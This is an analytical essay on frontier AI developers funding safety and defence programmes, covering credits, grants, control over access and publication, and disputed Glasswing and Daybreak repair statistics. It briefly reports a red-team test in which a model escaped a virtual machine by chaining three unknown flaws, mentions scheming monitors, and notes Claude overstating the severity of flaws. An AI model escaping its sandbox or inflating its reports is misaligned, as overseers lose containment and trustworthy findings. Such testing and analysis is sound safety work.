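# AI developers funding their own safety and defence projects: incentives, independence and precedents

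## What AI developers fund and who controls it

Frontier developers are the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies also pay for much of the work meant to keep AI from doing harm. They employ researchers who test the models and train them to behave safely, and they give money, or free use of their models, to outsiders: academics, volunteer programmers, water utilities, vaccine developers. The announced sums have grown quickly. In 2023 OpenAI put $10 million into grants for outside safety research, and in September 2026 it committed $1 billion to a single cybersecurity programme. (The first figure was for research grants and the second is mostly access to OpenAI's own products, so the two are not directly comparable.)

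People disagree about how far to trust safety and defence programmes when the funder also controls the AI system. Some think developers ought to pay, because they create the risk and own the best tools for reducing it. Others expect safety work funded by a company to end up serving the company. A middle position is that developers should pay but have no say over the work. How far a programme can be trusted depends largely on who makes which decisions within it, and programmes differ considerably in this.

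### Safety work and defence projects

Safety work concerns the behaviour and safeguards of AI models themselves. A defence project makes other people harder to harm, for example by fixing software flaws or detecting outbreaks early. This protection helps no matter which AI model an attacker uses. "Defence" here means protection against cyberattacks, engineered diseases and failures of AI systems, not military contracts.

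*Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes both OpenAI's safety work and its defence work on biological risk. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards. It was the first model the company treated as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework, its own rulebook for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI also trains its models to handle risky biological requests more safely and monitors how people use them. This safety work makes OpenAI's models harder to misuse, but does nothing about a person who turns to a rival's model. For defence, OpenAI gives a biology model to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which tries to speed up vaccines against epidemic threats. This counts as defence because a vaccine works the same way whichever model, if any, helped to start the outbreak.

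Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a grant programme at the company's affiliated charity, makes nearly the same distinction in *Resilience in the age of AI*. He separates "AI model safety", which concerns how the systems behave, from "bio-resilience" and "cyber-resilience", and groups them all under AI resilience. He adds that the early OpenAI team thought a good outcome depended mainly on the technical problem of aligning models with human intent, and that he and his colleagues now see this as only one part of the job. He also includes research on how AI affects young people under AI resilience, though it does not fit neatly under either term here.

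Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) is harder to classify because it combines safety work with a defence project. Anthropic had built Claude Mythos Preview, a model that surpasses all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws, and chose not to release it generally. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. Withholding the model from general release is a safeguard, and therefore safety work. Repairing the software is defence work, because no attacker can exploit a flaw once it is fixed. Most of the cybersecurity programmes below also combine the two, because the tool that the developer provides itself needs safeguards.

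### In-house work

In an in-house programme, the developer's own staff do the work under its own management. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. Volunteers maintain many such projects, and large parts of the internet and of Anthropic's own infrastructure run on them. Anthropic pays for this work through its payroll and computing bill rather than through a grant, so there is no award to compare with the other programmes' figures.

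Anthropic also set the terms of disclosure. It reports a flaw to the software's maintainers and reveals the details once a fix is in place. For many of the flaws it had not yet disclosed in April 2026, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from the details. The company can use the hash to prove later what it knew without revealing the details yet. Google DeepMind has comparable in-house tools. Its security head, Four Flynn, named three, OSS-Fuzz, Big Sleep and CodeMender, in a Linux Foundation (2026) press release about a separate, shared grant.

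Developers also do much of their safety work in-house. Zaremba writes that AI companies are putting "substantial resources" into model safety, but he gives no figure.

### Usage credits

Most of the large announced sums are usage credits: free or subsidised use of a developer's models, which companies usually count at list price and not in cash. (What credits cost the giver is a separate matter, taken up later.)

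Glasswing began on 7 April 2026 with up to $100 million in credits and $4 million in cash, so about 4% of the package was cash. The eleven outside launch partners were mostly very large firms, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and NVIDIA, but also included the nonprofit Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. The credits were to cover "substantial usage" during a research preview, after which participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. (A token is a fragment of text, often shorter than a word.) At those prices, $100 million buys 4 trillion input tokens or 800 billion output tokens. Partners agreed to share information with one another as far as they could, and Anthropic promised a public report within 90 days. The company also suggested that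 an independent third-party body might be the right host for such work in the medium term.

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each new member had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October Anthropic announced that existing members would move into the "Specialized Access" tier of its Cyber Verification Program. Through this program, the company vets security professionals and loosens its models' restrictions for those who qualify.

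On 21 August, Anthropic added the Defender Advantage Fund for open-source software. It holds $35 million, again in credits rather than cash, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). The fund supports organisations that patch live flaws in widely used projects, automate scanning and patching in ways other projects can copy, or try designs that resist whole classes of attack. Anthropic planned to start with a small number of larger pilot grants and to name the first recipients in the following weeks.

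OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), announced on 3 September, commits $1 billion to help organisations with few security staff use the company's cybersecurity models, which it sells under the name Daybreak. The commitment is ten times the size of Glasswing's credits, and OpenAI aims for recipients to use it up within six months, by early March 2027. The programme will focus first on the United States, with priority for water and wastewater systems, electric grid operators, state and local governments, community and regional banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers. It includes a pilot that combines model access with guided training, run with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which supplies threat warnings and incident help to thousands of public organisations.

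It is unclear what the $1 billion consists of, because OpenAI describes it in one place as subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships, and in another as subsidised access alone. OpenAI published neither a split between these nor a rate of subsidy, so recipients may still have to pay something. It was clearer about an earlier and much smaller offer, made after attacks on American water systems, which gave the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, Daybreak access and technical help.

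Rosalind Biodefense applies the same method to disease. According to *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age*, a policy plan OpenAI published on 4 June 2026, the company introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research, in April 2026. The programme sponsors access to the model for vetted teams working in areas such as outbreak detection, epidemic modelling and medical countermeasures. OpenAI did not give a dollar total for the programme. It also opened the model to selected US government and allied partners. It is working with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which is studying how AI could help design countermeasures, and with the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which plans to use the model to speed up enzyme screening.

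The application terms for Rosalind are more detailed than those for Daybreak. OpenAI's *Rosalind Biodefense Program* asks applicants who is involved, how they will make results available to others, and what they could do with different levels of funding. OpenAI reviews the proposals itself on a rolling basis. It wants teams to license or distribute their work for the greatest public benefit and prioritizes those with a clear plan to do so.

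Credits for outside safety research have been tiny by comparison. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded what seven developers offered researchers as of mid-2025. Anthropic gave safety researchers $1,000 in credits, sometimes more, and OpenAI gave up to $1,000. Both applied their standard usage policies.

### Cash grants from the companies

A company grant is money that the developer pays directly to an outside organisation. One example is Glasswing's $4 million, whose recipients are on record. Anthropic gave $2.5 million through the Linux Foundation to two of its security initiatives, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation. It gave the other $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects and is using the money for infrastructure such as build systems and security processes. Jim Zemlin,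 who heads the Linux Foundation, welcomed the programme on behalf of the maintainers. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026) stressed that maintainers would get the tools free, since advanced security had previously been a luxury for organisations with large budgets.

Anthropic made a similar gift in January 2026, when it agreed to give the Python Software Foundation $1.5 million over two years. The programmer Willison (2026) noted that the gift focused on security but would also support the foundation's core work on the Python programming language.

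The largest company grant for safety work on the Future of Life Institute's list is OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants of 2023, the $10 million programme mentioned above. It paid for technical research on keeping AI systems safe once they exceed human ability, including interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Anthropic ran a one-off programme in 2024 that paid outside groups to develop tests of advanced capabilities. The institute found no mentoring or funding for outside safety researchers at DeepSeek, Meta, xAI or Zhipu AI, and found mentoring but no grants at Google DeepMind.

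### The OpenAI Foundation

An affiliated foundation is a charity with legal or financial ties to the developer. The OpenAI Foundation is by far the largest and, unusually, controls the company it is tied to. OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In a reorganisation in October 2025, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the operating company became OpenAI Group PBC. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' returns. The Foundation kept control after the reorganisation (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026).

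The OpenAI Foundation controls OpenAI Group because the terms of the reorganisation let it appoint and remove the company's directors. It held about 26% of the shares in October 2025, and an ordinary investor with a stake that size would not have this power.

The OpenAI Foundation's assets are almost entirely a stake in OpenAI, so its capacity to give rises and falls with the company's valuation. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026), which quotes a New York Times account of the Foundation's tax filing, reports that at the end of 2025 the Foundation held about $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and rights to a further $26.8 billion in shares. It had started that year with about $14 million on hand and is now the largest American charity by estimated assets.

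The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion, about 15% of what its stake in OpenAI was worth at the end of 2025, to life sciences and AI resilience, without fixing how much goes to each. When it made its first grants under its new name, it had not said how quickly it would spend the money, according to The Hill's *OpenAI awards $40.5M to a wide range of nonprofits*. In early 2026, the Foundation's board chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the next year across life sciences, jobs, resilience and community programmes. His note, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, also announced that Wojciech Zaremba would lead the resilience work.

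In an essay a little later in 2026, Zaremba wrote that the Foundation was "working to finalize" its first resilience grants, worth more than $130 million, and would make them public soon. The total was about half of one per cent of the $25 billion. The grants were for biosecurity, model safety, the effects of AI on young people, and cybersecurity, which Taylor's earlier note had not listed.

It is still unclear who received the resilience grants. Zaremba's essay names no recipients, and the OpenAI Foundation's home page describes the programme in one line and lists no grantees. The Foundation has published more about some of its other grants. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026), published on 15 September, describes more than $125 million in life-science grants and names some of the projects, such as OpenADMET, which builds open datasets on how the body absorbs drugs. *Supporting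 Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) names all 163 local nonprofits that share a $50 million fund. Those grants are unrestricted, and recipients may use any company's AI tools or none. It is not public whether the resilience grants carry the same terms.

By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion in grant commitments over eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). That total covers every programme, so it does not show how much of the resilience money has been paid out.

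### Pooled funds

In pooled funding, several companies give money to a body that none of them controls, which holds and spends it. One example is the AI Safety Fund, which dates from late 2023 and has received a little over $10 million. Its company donors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association. Its philanthropic donors included Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn.

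The nonprofit Meridian Institute ran the AI Safety Fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was winding down, and the Frontier Model Forum took over management. So no single company controls the money, but an association founded by the company donors now does. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists eleven recipients, chosen from over 100 proposals, who received more than $5 million between them. Apollo Research is building monitors that check AI agents for scheming, which is safety work, while the California Institute of Technology is developing a detector for biological threats that imitate known proteins, which is a defence project. The Forum intends to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

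A second pool funds software security. On 17 March 2026 Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI gave a combined $12.5 million to the Linux Foundation. Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation manage the money. Three weeks later Anthropic announced $2.5 million of its own for the same two initiatives as part of Glasswing, so the same organisations can hold pooled money and a single company's grant at once.

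### Five controls

The form of the funding does not fully determine who controls a project, and a developer may pay for one without running it. Five questions are worth considering separately: who pays, who chooses the questions and the people, who grants access, who may publish, and who must act on the findings.

Access can matter more than money in safety research, because some experiments need more than the public version of a model allows. Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, employee-level access to its models, according to the Future of Life Institute. An outside grant could not have provided that access without the company's consent. Anthropic gave up some control over publication in its 2024 programme for outside tests, which it designed so that grantees could distribute the tests to governments, researchers and other developers.

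The table applies the five controls to the main cases. "Not announced" means that the funder attached no public rule on the point.

| Programme | Who pays | Who chooses the questions and people | Who grants access | Who may publish | Who must act on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own scanning of open-source code | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, to its own staff | Anthropic, which withholds details until a fix exists | Not announced; maintainers decide |
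| Project Glasswing (credits) | Anthropic, then the members at list price | Anthropic picks the members; members pick what to scan | Anthropic, under its security requirements | Members share what they can; Anthropic promised a public report | Not announced; the software's owner decides |
| Glasswing grant to Apache | Anthropic | Apache, within infrastructure and security | None needed to spend the cash | Apache | Apache and its projects |
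| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders | OpenAI, possibly with part payment by recipients | OpenAI sets priorities; recipients work on their own systems | OpenAI | Not announced | Not announced; each utility, bank or agency decides |
| Rosalind Biodefense | OpenAI | Applicants propose; OpenAI selects | OpenAI | Recipients, whom OpenAI expects to share results | Not announced |
| OpenAI Foundation, AI resilience | The Foundation, whose wealth is its OpenAI stake | The Foundation, with an OpenAI co-founder in charge | Each developer, for its own models | Not announced | Not announced |
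| AI Safety Fund | Four developers and several philanthropies | The fund's manager: Meridian at first, now the Forum | Each developer, for its own models | Not announced | Not announced |

Moving the money to an outside body changes who chooses the grantees, but not who controls access to models and records. The AI Safety Fund can choose its own grantees, but a grantee who needs unreleased models or internal records still has to ask the developer. Third-party assessors, the outside organisations that test models or check safety claims, also have to ask.

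The last column works differently for defence work and safety research. A Glasswing member that finds a flaw in its own software can repair it and has its own reasons to do so. An open-source maintainer may be told of a flaw but have no staff to handle the report, and the cash grants and the Defender Advantage Fund are meant to fill that gap. Safety research findings usually concern a developer's model, and only that developer can retrain the model, restrict it or delay its release. None of the grant programmes in the table came with a public promise by a developer to do any of those things if a grantee found a serious problem.

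## The case for developers paying for defence

On 27 August 2026, more than 100 technology and cybersecurity companies published an open letter about a "narrowing window" to prepare public services for AI-enabled attacks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pledges $1bn to Bring its AI Cybersecurity Tools to Essential Services* (2026), the signatories urged frontier developers to provide responsible access to their models and to help organisations, especially those that run critical infrastructure, use them. OpenAI signed the letter and announced its $1 billion programme a week later. The demand that developers support defence therefore comes partly from developers, who also have commercial reasons for making it, but the arguments should still be judged on their merits.

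### Why the developer should pay

Environmental policy handles similar cases with the polluter-pays principle, under which whoever creates a risk to others should bear the cost of reducing it. Otherwise the cost falls on people who never chose the risk, and the company that created it has too little reason to limit it. Anthropic has come close to accepting the premise that AI developers create such a risk. In May 2026 it wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse of models like Mythos Preview, and that releasing one without such safeguards would make flawed software far cheaper and easier to exploit. A company that has said this about its own product would struggle to argue that water utilities and volunteer programmers should cover the cost.

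The polluter-pays principle would require more than AI developers now offer. A factory usually pays what a law or regulator sets, while AI developers decide how much to give and to whom. A defence project also protects people from every developer's models, so a company that funds one covers part of the risk its rivals create, and rivals that give nothing still benefit. Taken strictly, the principle probably supports a levy on all frontier developers more strongly than voluntary gifts from some of them.

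Another argument does not depend on blame. Only the developer has its newest model, and it usually learns first what the model can do. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) gives an example. OpenAI staff were running safety evaluations on GPT-5.5 when they came across a flaw in the Firefox browser. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin, and five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew. Access to the newest model also seems to matter a lot for how much defenders find. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Anthropic model. (The two versions contain different code, so the comparison is rough.)

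OpenAI also describes a "defender's window", a short and shrinking period in which defenders can use AI to repair weaknesses before attackers exploit them. If a developer builds a model that finds flaws attackers cannot yet find, and limits it to approved users for some months, those users can repair the flaws before attackers obtain a similar model. Attackers will then find less to exploit. Giving defenders the same help a year later would be much less useful, which is a good reason for the six-month target in OpenAI's $1 billion programme.

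There is decent evidence that the window is short. Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) cites CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, on which language models' scores rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* reports rapid gains in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run outside the developer's control. But the argument also depends on the window being long enough for defenders to repair the flaws and for users to install the repairs, which is much less certain.

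Supporters of developer funding regard the obvious alternative, public money, as too slow and too small. Axios notes that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their defences. After the attacks on American water systems, OpenAI could offer credits and technical help without waiting for a legislature. Even large public bodies depend on the companies for access to their models. CyberScoop reported that the European Commission was in talks with OpenAI in May 2026 about using its models to find flaws.

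This argument is plausible but incomplete, because developer money can arrive sooner than public money without being a substitute for it. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for public spending to compare with its $1 billion, and model access does not replace everything a public budget buys. Many utilities also need more workers who understand the physical systems they protect, according to Axios. Doug Merritt, who runs the cloud security company Aviatrix and so also has a commercial interest, told CyberScoop that the damage from a breach depends on how far an intruder can move before anyone notices, and that no patching tool solves this problem.

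Safety research also needs frontier models. Trail of Bits, a security firm that works with OpenAI, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to escape from a virtual machine, a simulated computer that engineers use to confine AI agents. According to Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers*, the model escaped three times. The third time, it found three previously unknown flaws and combined them into a working attack. A researcher with a weaker model might well have concluded that the virtual machine was secure.

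However, this is mainly an argument for access. A developer could give access to its models to researchers paid by a government or an unconnected charity, and the research would benefit just as much. This also applies to much of the argument about having the newest model. Defenders need the developer's cooperation, but whether they also need its money depends on what other funding they can get.

### Zaremba's argument for resilience

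A developer that accepts all this could still ask why it should spend money on defence rather than on making its own models safer. Wojciech Zaremba answered that question in the 1 June 2026 essay that set out the OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme.

Zaremba compares AI with earlier technologies that reshaped societies. Fire kept people warm but also burned down their cities, and societies gradually responded with fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire departments and building codes. After Thomas Edison's Pearl Street Station lit part of Manhattan in 1882, electricity caused fires and electrocutions, and some cities debated abandoning it. Insulated wires, circuit breakers, a national code and independent testing bodies such as Underwriters Laboratories then made it safe enough for everyday use. Zaremba concludes that no general-purpose technology "ever made itself safe". AI differs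 mainly in speed. Societies took millennia to become resilient to fire and decades to become resilient to electricity, but they have only years to do the same for AI, so people must build the protections alongside the technology.

Zaremba was blunter in an interview with the journalist Alex Heath. "There is no way to align fire," he said, and he made the same claim about electricity (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI's quiet co-founder steps out*). He added that even if OpenAI made the safest models of all, that would not solve the problem of lost jobs.

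The argument is strongest for misuse, because aligning one developer's models does not stop an attacker from using another's. In its biosecurity plans, the Foundation therefore prioritises protections that work against any pathogen, such as protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, so nobody has to predict which pathogen an attacker would choose or which model would help design it.

The comparison with fire is weaker. Heath observed that the word "resilience" presents AI's advance as inevitable, something for society to withstand. Nobody could have withheld fire, but developers decide how to train each model and whether to release it, and Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Electricity does not fit Zaremba's claim well either, because insulation and circuit breakers are changes to the electrical system itself and so look more like alignment than like a fire department.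 Zaremba is more careful in his essay than in his interview. There he still calls alignment critical and includes model safety among the programme's four areas.

The history also gives limited support for having the developer run the defence. Many of the protections Zaremba lists came from public bodies, standards and independent testers, and he calls for independent institutions to evaluate AI models. His argument is a good reason to spend money on resilience, but it doesn't establish who should control the spending.

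### What Glasswing has found and fixed

Project Glasswing gives the best evidence on whether developer-funded defence works, because Anthropic publishes counts for part of it. Its dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) tracks the flaws that Mythos Preview and other Claude models find in open-source software. Each flaw starts as a "candidate", which a model suspects but nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms may then try to reproduce it and, if it is real, write a report for the software's maintainers. Anthropic sends other candidates straight to maintainers without that check, in some cases because the maintainers asked for all of them. The last stage is the release of a patch, which users may not yet have installed.

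The table follows these stages over about five months. The May figures come from Anthropic's first update, The Next Web (confirmed flaws) and *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026; reports and patches). The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Patrick Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, and has become Glasswing's most persistent critic.

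| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | Early September 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates found | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed on review | 1,726 | not available | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, by Anthropic's count | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, by VulnCheck's count | not available | 202 | 217 |

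By Anthropic's figures, maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. Over the same period, the number of reported flaws without a known patch rose from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026), published in Infosecurity Magazine, reports a less favourable count by VulnCheck. Anthropic's public ledger of flaws it has reported or plans to report then had 7,349 entries. VulnCheck found that 217 were marked fixed, another 4,866 had been reported to maintainers, 193 had not yet been reported, 1,654 were duplicates and 419 had been withdrawn. Anthropic did not respond to the magazine's request for comment before publication.

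VulnCheck and Anthropic agree almost exactly on how many flaws Anthropic reported. VulnCheck's figures of 217 and 4,866 add up to 5,083, and Anthropic's total is 5,087. But Anthropic counts 629 flaws as fixed by maintainers, while VulnCheck counts 217. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German trade article, traced this gap to definitions. Anthropic includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. VulnCheck includes only flaws with the status "fixed" in the ledger.

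VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports only 15 additional fixes between September and November, while Anthropic's broader count rose by 208. The larger figure is probably closer to the true number of repairs, since the ledger's status appears to lag behind them. But Anthropic's models also produced almost 12,000 new candidates in those two months, so the backlog grew quickly by either count.

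VulnCheck also seems to have misread the rise in duplicates from 2 to more than 1,600. Garrity took it as confirmation of his warning that others would find and fix the flaws while Anthropic waited. However, Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a second copy of one of Anthropic's own findings. The copies show that Anthropic sorted its findings poorly, and removing them lowered some of its totals in November. Garrity also found 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them, which is better evidence for his warning.

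Accuracy is disputed as well. Reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked, but they had checked only about a sixth of all candidates, and the figure includes flaws that maintainers already knew about or are unlikely to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had published, he rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed 6 as low severity and had yet to assess 9. Anton Arapov of OpenSSL, whose encryption software protects much internet traffic, found Anthropic's reports as good as those from people and sometimes better, according to *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026). Claude seems to exaggerate severity. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Garrity found in September that Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity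 classes, while the maintainers put 51.3% there.

None of these figures include the flaws that Glasswing's members fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in its first update that members had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws after about a month, including 400 at the internet company Cloudflare. Outsiders can't count how many of these were repaired, although Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws. Members may make repairs faster than open-source projects do. Business customers used another Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic attributed the speed largely to companies fixing their own code without going through volunteers. The open-source count therefore probably understates what Glasswing has achieved, by an unknown amount.

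### Whether the backlog helps attackers

Finding flaws faster than people can fix them might leave the world less safe. An unknown flaw is dangerous only once an attacker finds it, but reporting it tells more people, any of whom could leak it. Under a convention that Anthropic follows, the finder publishes a flaw after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. An overloaded maintainer may not fix the flaw in time. A patch can also reveal the flaw before users have installed it, and AI helps attackers build an attack faster. A report of a dangerous flaw can also go unread among hundreds about minor ones.

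Anthropic has conceded much of this. In its May update, it acknowledged that a period of rapid discovery and slow patching "presents new risks", and reported that some maintainers had asked it to slow down. It gave three reasons for the low number of patches: the 90 days had barely begun, it was probably missing some patches, and Mythos Preview was adding to an already overloaded system. Later figures weaken the first reason. Anthropic had reported about 1,600 flaws by 22 May, and by November maintainers had patched 629, including any reported after that date. Even allowing for duplicates among the early reports, many of those flaws probably went far beyond 90 days without a known patch.

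There is little evidence of harm so far. VulnCheck has tracked 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in the CVE list, the standard public catalogue of software flaws, and knows of two that attackers have exploited. One was a critical flaw in the publishing software Ghost that let anyone read a site's database without logging in. VulnCheck presents the low number as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The number is also mild evidence against the idea that Glasswing is helping attackers. But it covers only publicly recorded flaws and attacks that someone noticed, and the worry is mostly about flaws that remain secret and unrepaired.

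Anthropic's main reply is that the flaws exist whether or not it looks for them, and that other companies will soon have models able to find them. Some of the evidence supports this. The security firm Calif used an OpenAI model to find a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and another firm, Wiz, found the same flaw independently. If rediscovery is common, leaving flaws unreported protects nobody for long. This reply justifies looking for flaws, but not sending out reports faster than maintainers can read them.

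Anthropic states in its disclosure policy that a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding it reports, that it includes a candidate patch where it has one, and that it contacts a project before sending large volumes of findings. Its practice appears looser than the policy, since 3,225 of the 5,087 flaws reported by November went directly to maintainers without review by an outside firm.

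In October Anthropic also launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends unreviewed findings to projects that sign up. Anthropic launched it because its reviewers could not keep up; they had checked only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* recommends the service only to projects that can already handle verified reports of serious flaws. Projects may pause the reports or leave, and unconfirmed findings carry no 90-day deadline. In an early trial, professional testers examined 97 serious findings and judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and 1 invalid. That is a good result, but the service still moves the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. This removes Anthropic's bottleneck but does little about the shortage of people to make repairs.

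### What Daybreak has delivered

OpenAI responded to the same problem by providing engineers as well as the model. In June 2026 it launched Patch the Planet with Trail of Bits as part of Daybreak. A Trail of Bits engineer spends a week on a project, reproduces each suspected flaw, removes duplicates, reassesses severity and writes patches. Maintainers decide which patches to accept. OpenAI acknowledged that the engineers' work is necessary because its models produce many false positives, which could add to the backlog.

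This programme supplies most of the public evidence of repairs under Daybreak. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) counted 37 merged patches at launch, some of which added tests and security tools as well as fixing bugs. By early November the firm had reviewed 72 codebases and reported 2,055 issues. It had written patches for 679 of them, and maintainers had accepted 472.

Maintainers had accepted patches for 23% of the reported issues, about twice the share patched under Glasswing. The comparison is loose, since Trail of Bits chooses the projects and counts "issues", which may include more than security flaws. Still, it makes sense that reports with a tested patch lead to more repairs. KIberblick's publisher, which runs its own small flaw-finding project, checks every finding before reporting it and says maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings. But careful checking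 limits the volume, and it would be hard to give thousands of projects a week of an expert's time each.

Patch the Planet has a backlog too, with two-thirds of its reported issues unpatched in November. There are signs of the problem even in the favourable comments that Trail of Bits chose to publish. One maintainer welcomed "hundreds of actionable bug reports", and another expected to need a while to get through the findings.

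The clearest example of a repair is in PHP. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* described in October how PHP's maintainers led two months of work on the fixes, while OpenAI, Wiz, Cloudflare and others helped prepare protections before the flaws became public. This is close to the outcome expected under the defender's-window argument, although Wiz found the flaws independently, so they might have come to light without OpenAI.

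For the rest of Daybreak, the public numbers mostly measure uptake or discovery:

- Thousands of people in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak on 3 September. That was the day OpenAI announced the $1 billion, so the figure does not measure what the money has done.
- Utilities from 40 states and the District of Columbia came to a meeting that week. As Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out, this measures attendance.
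- NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*.
- GPT-6 Cyber, a model OpenAI introduced on 5 November, helped to find 81 unknown flaws in Firefox and produced 948 exploits that give an attacker greater control of a Linux system, as reported in The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026). These are counts of flaws and attacks found, so they do not show how many repairs followed.

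OpenAI reports that water utilities used its earlier, smaller offer to develop patches and confirm that they worked while keeping the water running, but it gives no figures. Only uptake is known for the utilities, local governments and community banks that the $1 billion is meant to reach first.

OpenAI seems aware that finding vulnerabilities is easier than fixing them. "A vulnerability report does not protect an organization," it wrote in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026). On 12 November it launched Daybreak Defense Factory, a tool meant to speed up preparing fixes, according to Le Monde Informatique's *OpenAI enrichit Daybreak de deux outils d’IA pour traquer les failles* (2026). It is too early to tell whether the tool will reduce the backlog.

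### Dependence on one supplier

If one company owns the most capable defensive tool, it decides who can use it. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that OpenAI initially limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because of what it could do in the wrong hands. Many other organisations can benefit from OpenAI's cyber models only through an approved security firm, which may not pass its access on to customers under the partner programme's terms. A supplier can also raise prices, change its rules or withdraw a model, and an organisation that has built its security work around subsidised credits would have to adjust.

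The developers reply that open access would be worse. A model that finds flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so someone has to check who is using it. The developers have also widened access over time. Anthropic expanded Glasswing in June (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*) and moved to three tiers of access in October (Todd, *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*). OpenAI has published the design of its flaw-fixing system for others to adapt. Anthropic notes that generally available models can already find many flaws, though not the most sophisticated ones.

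These replies are reasons for having a gatekeeper, but not for making the developer the gatekeeper. The developer could in principle apply rules set by a government or an independent body. Wider access also helps only those the company admits.

Competition may offer better protection. Curl has received reports from Anthropic and joined Patch the Planet, so it does not rely on one company. A small water utility is in a weaker position because it may have nobody who can evaluate a second supplier or manage the switch. The utility would still keep its patches after its subsidised credits run out, though it may have to pay for the next round of scanning.

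How soon open-weight models catch up will determine how long both the defender's window and any dependence on the leading developers last. If open-weight models soon match GPT-6 Cyber, defenders will have alternatives, but attackers will have the same models and the window will have closed. If the leading developers keep a long lead, defenders will have more time to make repairs, and the developers will control access for longer.

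## The case that self-funded safety serves the funder

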